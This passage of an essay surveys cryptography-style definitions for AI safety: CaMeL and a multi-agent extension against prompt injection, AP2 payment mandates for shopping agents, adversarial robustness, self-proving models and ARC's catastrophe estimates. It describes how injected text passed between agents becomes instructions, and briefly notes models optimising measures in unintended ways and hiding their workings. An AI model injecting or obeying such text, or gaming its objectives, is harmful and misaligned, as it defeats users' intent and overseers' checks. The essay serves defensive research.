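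Strict separation makes some tasks impossible, including some that people hire human assistants to do. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) gives the example of tasks whose steps are specified in the untrusted text. If a user tells her agent to do whatever her manager's latest email asks, the privileged model can't write the plan without reading the email.

The penalty may shrink as models improve. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested a stricter version of CaMeL with five models and found that the penalty was smaller with more capable models and modest with the strongest.

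They wrote the stricter version because CaMeL was designed for one agent, while companies increasingly have one agent delegate work to others. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that a group of agents can fail even if CaMeL protects each of them, because one agent may treat something as data but pass it to another as an instruction. Krawczyk had found something similar in 2001, when he combined a secure cipher with a secure MAC and got an insecure result. To fix the problem, Peters-Gill and colleagues give untrusted data its own channel between agents. In their tests, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0.0% with the separate channel.

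CaMeL leaves the policies themselves undefined. It enforces whatever rules somebody writes, and those rules look at one action at a time. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a security team whose agent must have an open ticket for each incident, and must resolve or escalate it before finishing. This rule concerns the whole run. Their extension, CaMeLoT, turns the agent's plan into a finite set of states and checks formulas such as

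Always(the ticket is open ⇒ Eventually(the ticket is closed))

before the agent does anything. If the plan fails, the privileged model receives the offending sequence of steps and tries to repair it. An operator could state some of an agent's authorised scope in this way. Somebody still has to come up with the rule, though. CaMeLoT can have a language model draft formulas from the user's request, but no proof shows that a formula means what the user meant.

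### Signing for what an agent buys

Card payments normally assume that a person clicks "buy". The documentation for Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) lists three problems that arise when an agent does it instead: verifying that the user authorised the purchase, knowing whether it reflects what she wanted, and determining who is accountable if it goes wrong. PayPal warned that without a common standard, fraud would increase and there would be no clear way to assign responsibility among shops, card issuers and networks. AP2 is a public specification that outsiders can analyse, as SET was in the 1990s.

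AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* treats the shopping agent as a potential attacker and relies on two signed documents called mandates. The Checkout Mandate shows the shop that the agent may buy a particular basket of goods, and the Payment Mandate shows the payment companies that it may pay for that basket. Both are tied to a hash of the basket that the shop has signed, so nobody can change the contents or the price afterwards.

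If the user is present, she sees and approves the final basket. Otherwise she signs "open" mandates in advance, which set out constraints and name the agent's public key. These mandates should expire as soon as the task allows. The agent later assembles a basket, signs "closed" mandates for it with its own key, and sends both sets. The shop and the payment companies check the signatures, the hashes and each constraint using deterministic code, not a language model. The screen where the user consents can't involve a language model either.

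Suppose a user allows her agent to spend up to $100 on running shoes, and it tries to buy a pair for $150. The shop's software compares the basket with the mandate and refuses. To get the purchase accepted, the agent would have to forge the user's signature, find another basket with the same hash, or deal with companies that skip their checks. The specification contains rules for checking mandates and no formal game or proof, but this argument is most of the way to a reduction. Theorists have had a suitable definition of forgery since the 1980s. (AP2 also lets approved agent providers vouch for the user's consent, and then the argument depends on them as well.)

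One rule is harder to enforce: an agent must not use the same open mandate for a second basket unless it has received a rejection for the first. The rule applies to the agent, which AP2 treats as untrusted, so a payment company would have to detect the reuse.

Before the user signs the mandates, the agent works out what she wants and drafts them. The AP2 specification explicitly leaves the details of this step out of scope. If she asks for a nice birthday present for her sister, the agent might propose "kitchen goods, under $100", and she might approve this without much thought. The agent could then buy steak knives and satisfy every constraint, even if the sister is a vegetarian. AP2's checks verify only that a purchase matches what the user signed, although AP2 describes them as verifying that it matches her intent. In a dispute, the mandates may help the shop more than the customer, much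 as a record of a correct PIN helped the bank.

### A definition that few deployers needed

Researchers on image classifiers had a precise definition long before they had much practical need for one. Around 2014, a paper showed that tiny changes to a picture can make a classifier give the wrong answer. In a 2024 talk to alignment researchers, the computer security researcher Nicholas Carlini showed a photograph of a cat that a good classifier identified correctly. After changes that no person would notice, the same classifier was 99% confident that the picture showed guacamole.

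The definition followed easily. Choose a small distance ε and measure

robust accuracy = the share of test images for which the classifier gives the right label to *every* image within distance ε

In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini admits that "No one is going to turn cats into guacamole." Some companies do face people who try to fool their classifiers, such as spammers, but a spammer has no reason to keep the changes invisibly small. Researchers chose to study invisibly small changes because the problem was simple and seemed to reveal something basic about machine learning.

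They wrote more than 9,000 papers on it in ten years and, by Carlini's account, made very little progress. The best results seemed to be improving steadily in 2020, then levelled off. He also showed how unreliable the published claims were. A defence published that year at a leading security conference fell to 5% accuracy under attack after he changed one character in its authors' own test.

This happened in a field where claims are unusually easy to check. Carlini said he could tell within two days whether a defence for image classifiers worked, and that he didn't think anyone could do this for a language model. He expected alignment to be harder because researchers can't write down the goal. An image has a correct label, but there is no agreed mathematical function that equals 1 whenever a model gives instructions for building a bomb and 0 otherwise. A chemistry textbook contains some of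 the facts in those instructions, and the same answer may be harmless to one reader but give another the last information they need to build a bomb. Carlini feared a stream of papers claiming that models were robust in a sense nobody could define or test.

Demand from deployers may not explain why some definitions succeeded and others failed. The image problem may simply be hard. Christ and colleagues could change how the software picks words, and CaMeL's designers could put ordinary code around the model, but a robust classifier has to classify every nearby image correctly by itself. Demand may still have helped indirectly. Engineers protecting an agent don't care whether the model resists hostile text, as long as the agent does nothing harmful, so they can choose an easier problem. Carlini similarly advised alignment researchers to look for problems that don't require them to solve robustness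 first.

### Can partial definitions add up?

Vinod Vaikuntanathan, a cryptographer at MIT, discussed alignment in a talk at the 2025 Theory of Cryptography Conference. In his slides, *Cryptography and AI*, he described several results on how people get around AI systems' safety measures, then wrote that "we still do not have definition(s) of alignment!"

Cryptographers have never had a single definition of security. They have separate definitions for encryption, signatures and key exchange, and they revised the one for encryption until it became AEAD. This suggests that researchers should not wait for a definition of alignment as a whole. They can define one property at a time and use each failure to find out what the definition left out, as Peters-Gill and colleagues did with CaMeL.

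A candidate for the next such property appears in the MIT course that Vaikuntanathan teaches with Shafi Goldwasser, who helped write the first definition of secure encryption in 1982. In their slides, in *Cryptography and Machine Learning*, Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan (2026) point out that a model with 99% accuracy on a benchmark may still be wrong about one patient's medical file. They describe "self-proving" models, which must convince a separate checking program that each answer is right. The checker must reject a wrong answer to *any* question with high probability, while the model only has to succeed on most questions of the usual kind. The guarantee therefore holds even if the model is dishonest. It requires a definition of a correct answer, which exists for much of mathematics but not for most advice.

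Partial definitions also need assumptions. A short essay, *A perspective on AI safety*, suggests basing them on regularities observed in large models, such as performance improving with size. Researchers would state a regularity as an explicit assumption, prove that a defence works if the assumption holds, and then attack the assumption directly. If the defence failed, they could tell whether the method or the assumption was at fault. Bellare and Rogaway did something similar when they assumed that DES behaves like a random permutation. But cryptanalysts had been attacking DES for well over a decade by then, whereas AI companies release new models every few months, which leaves less time to test assumptions about each one.

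What the existing definitions have in common makes the optimistic case weaker. Each one compares the system with something that somebody has already supplied:

| Definition | What the adversary controls | What counts as success | What the definition takes as given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undetectable watermark | The prompts | Telling the watermarked model from the original | The original model's output |
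| Control-flow integrity | The documents an agent reads | A step outside the plan | The user's request and the plan made from it |
| AP2's mandates, stated as a game | The shopping agent | An accepted purchase outside the constraints | The constraints the user signed |
| Small-perturbation robustness | Small changes to an image | A wrong label | The right label |

For alignment, the last column is the hard part. A definition of alignment has to specify what the user intends, and she may not have decided. An agent could satisfy the first three definitions and still buy something she didn't intend, such as the steak knives. Encryption avoids this problem because a scheme treats every message the same way, whatever it means, so its definition never has to mention meaning.

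Open-ended tasks make this worse. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, reports on a paper by 11 authors from organisations including IBM, ETH Zurich, Google and Microsoft. The paper's designs make agents safer by explicitly preventing them from solving arbitrary tasks. That restriction is reasonable for an agent that answers questions about orders, but companies are selling agents on the promise that they can do almost anything.

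Some definitions give guarantees that still hold when a company changes its model. The watermark theorem holds for any language model, and CaMeL's restrictions and AP2's checks are in ordinary code outside the model. But retraining can invalidate a claim about how the model itself behaves.

Training creates a further difficulty that cryptographers rarely face. Unlike cipher designers, AI developers adjust a model millions of times until it scores well on a chosen measure, and models often score well in ways the developers never intended. Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan therefore ask for a formal version of "doing what humans want" that remains stable under optimisation and still works as models become more capable. A definition adequate for judging today's model might fail once a developer trains the next one to satisfy it.

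### Estimating the chance of catastrophe

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of alignment, has one of the more mathematical proposals. "A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research" is one ARC researcher's own account of the plan. ARC wants to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe, including in ways that no test has triggered, and then train the model until the estimate is acceptably low.

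Ordinary testing can't do this, because a clean record on 3,000 tasks shows little about a failure that happens once in a billion. ARC's researchers want "mechanistic" estimates, which never assume that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. The essay illustrates the idea with prime factors. A number is even-type if it has an even number of prime factors and odd-type otherwise. Suppose somebody wants to estimate how far one type outnumbers the other among the numbers up to 2³⁰, and a test of 1,000 of them finds 530 even-type and 470 odd-type. Ordinary sampling suggests an even-type surplus of 60 in 1,000, or 6%, across the whole range. A mechanistic estimate starts from a reason to expect no surplus and adds only the 60 found in the tested numbers, which gives a surplus of 60 in about a billion. If the starting reason is wrong, the estimate can be badly wrong too, and somebody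 would then have to find the hidden structure and add it to the calculation.

ARC has a method of this kind that estimates the average output of a simple neural network more efficiently than sampling does. But the method works on average over networks with random weights, whereas trained networks have a great deal of structure. Cryptography gives a reason to worry that this structure could be hard to find. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. If a model's weights could hide its workings in this way, inspecting the finished model would not reveal them. ARC's researchers therefore plan to watch the structure form during training. According to the essay, they don't yet fully understand any non-trivial example.

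The plan also needs "something to align to", which the essay describes as a mathematically well-defined function that scores either a model's outputs or states of the world. The function has to exist, but it could be slow and impractical. The researcher favours an AI that keeps its user safe, helps her learn, and defers to her future judgement on questions she can't yet answer. The AI would have to make the world better by that judgement, not merely persuade her that it had. He calls this the most neglected part of ARC's agenda. ARC also hopes to detect when a model's output looks good for the wrong reasons, but nobody has stated this as a precise conjecture.

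ARC's proposal precisely formulates the question of how often a model does something terrible, but it leaves open what counts as terrible. People may be able to settle that for catastrophes, since they agree more readily about mass death than about minor matters. Even then, the definition would cover only the worst failures.

### Theorists and AI developers together

Carlini, a security researcher, spoke at a meeting of people who work on alignment, and began by calling himself one of the least knowledgeable people in the room on their subject. Vaikuntanathan presented alignment to cryptographers. He described cryptographers as putting theory first, expecting an adversary and asking for as much as possible, and machine-learning researchers as empirical, optimistic and pragmatic. Rogaway's two groups around 1990 differed in much the same way.

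Vaikuntanathan's slides end by mentioning a winter school on cryptography and machine learning. The MIT course began in February 2026, and one of its six modules covers robustness and alignment. The final project counts for 45% of the grade, and one suggested project is to try theoretical ideas about hidden backdoors on an existing public challenge. These events have produced warnings, open problems and students who know both fields, but no definition of alignment. They are also mainly academic, whereas half the people at Real World Crypto come from industry.

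Papers written jointly by companies and universities have produced more. The paper on design patterns has 11 authors, drawn from both. Peters-Gill and colleagues, who include researchers at Oxford and at a security company, gave a formal definition for multi-agent systems and a protocol that engineers can test. They started from CaMeL, which a company had built to address a problem in its own products.
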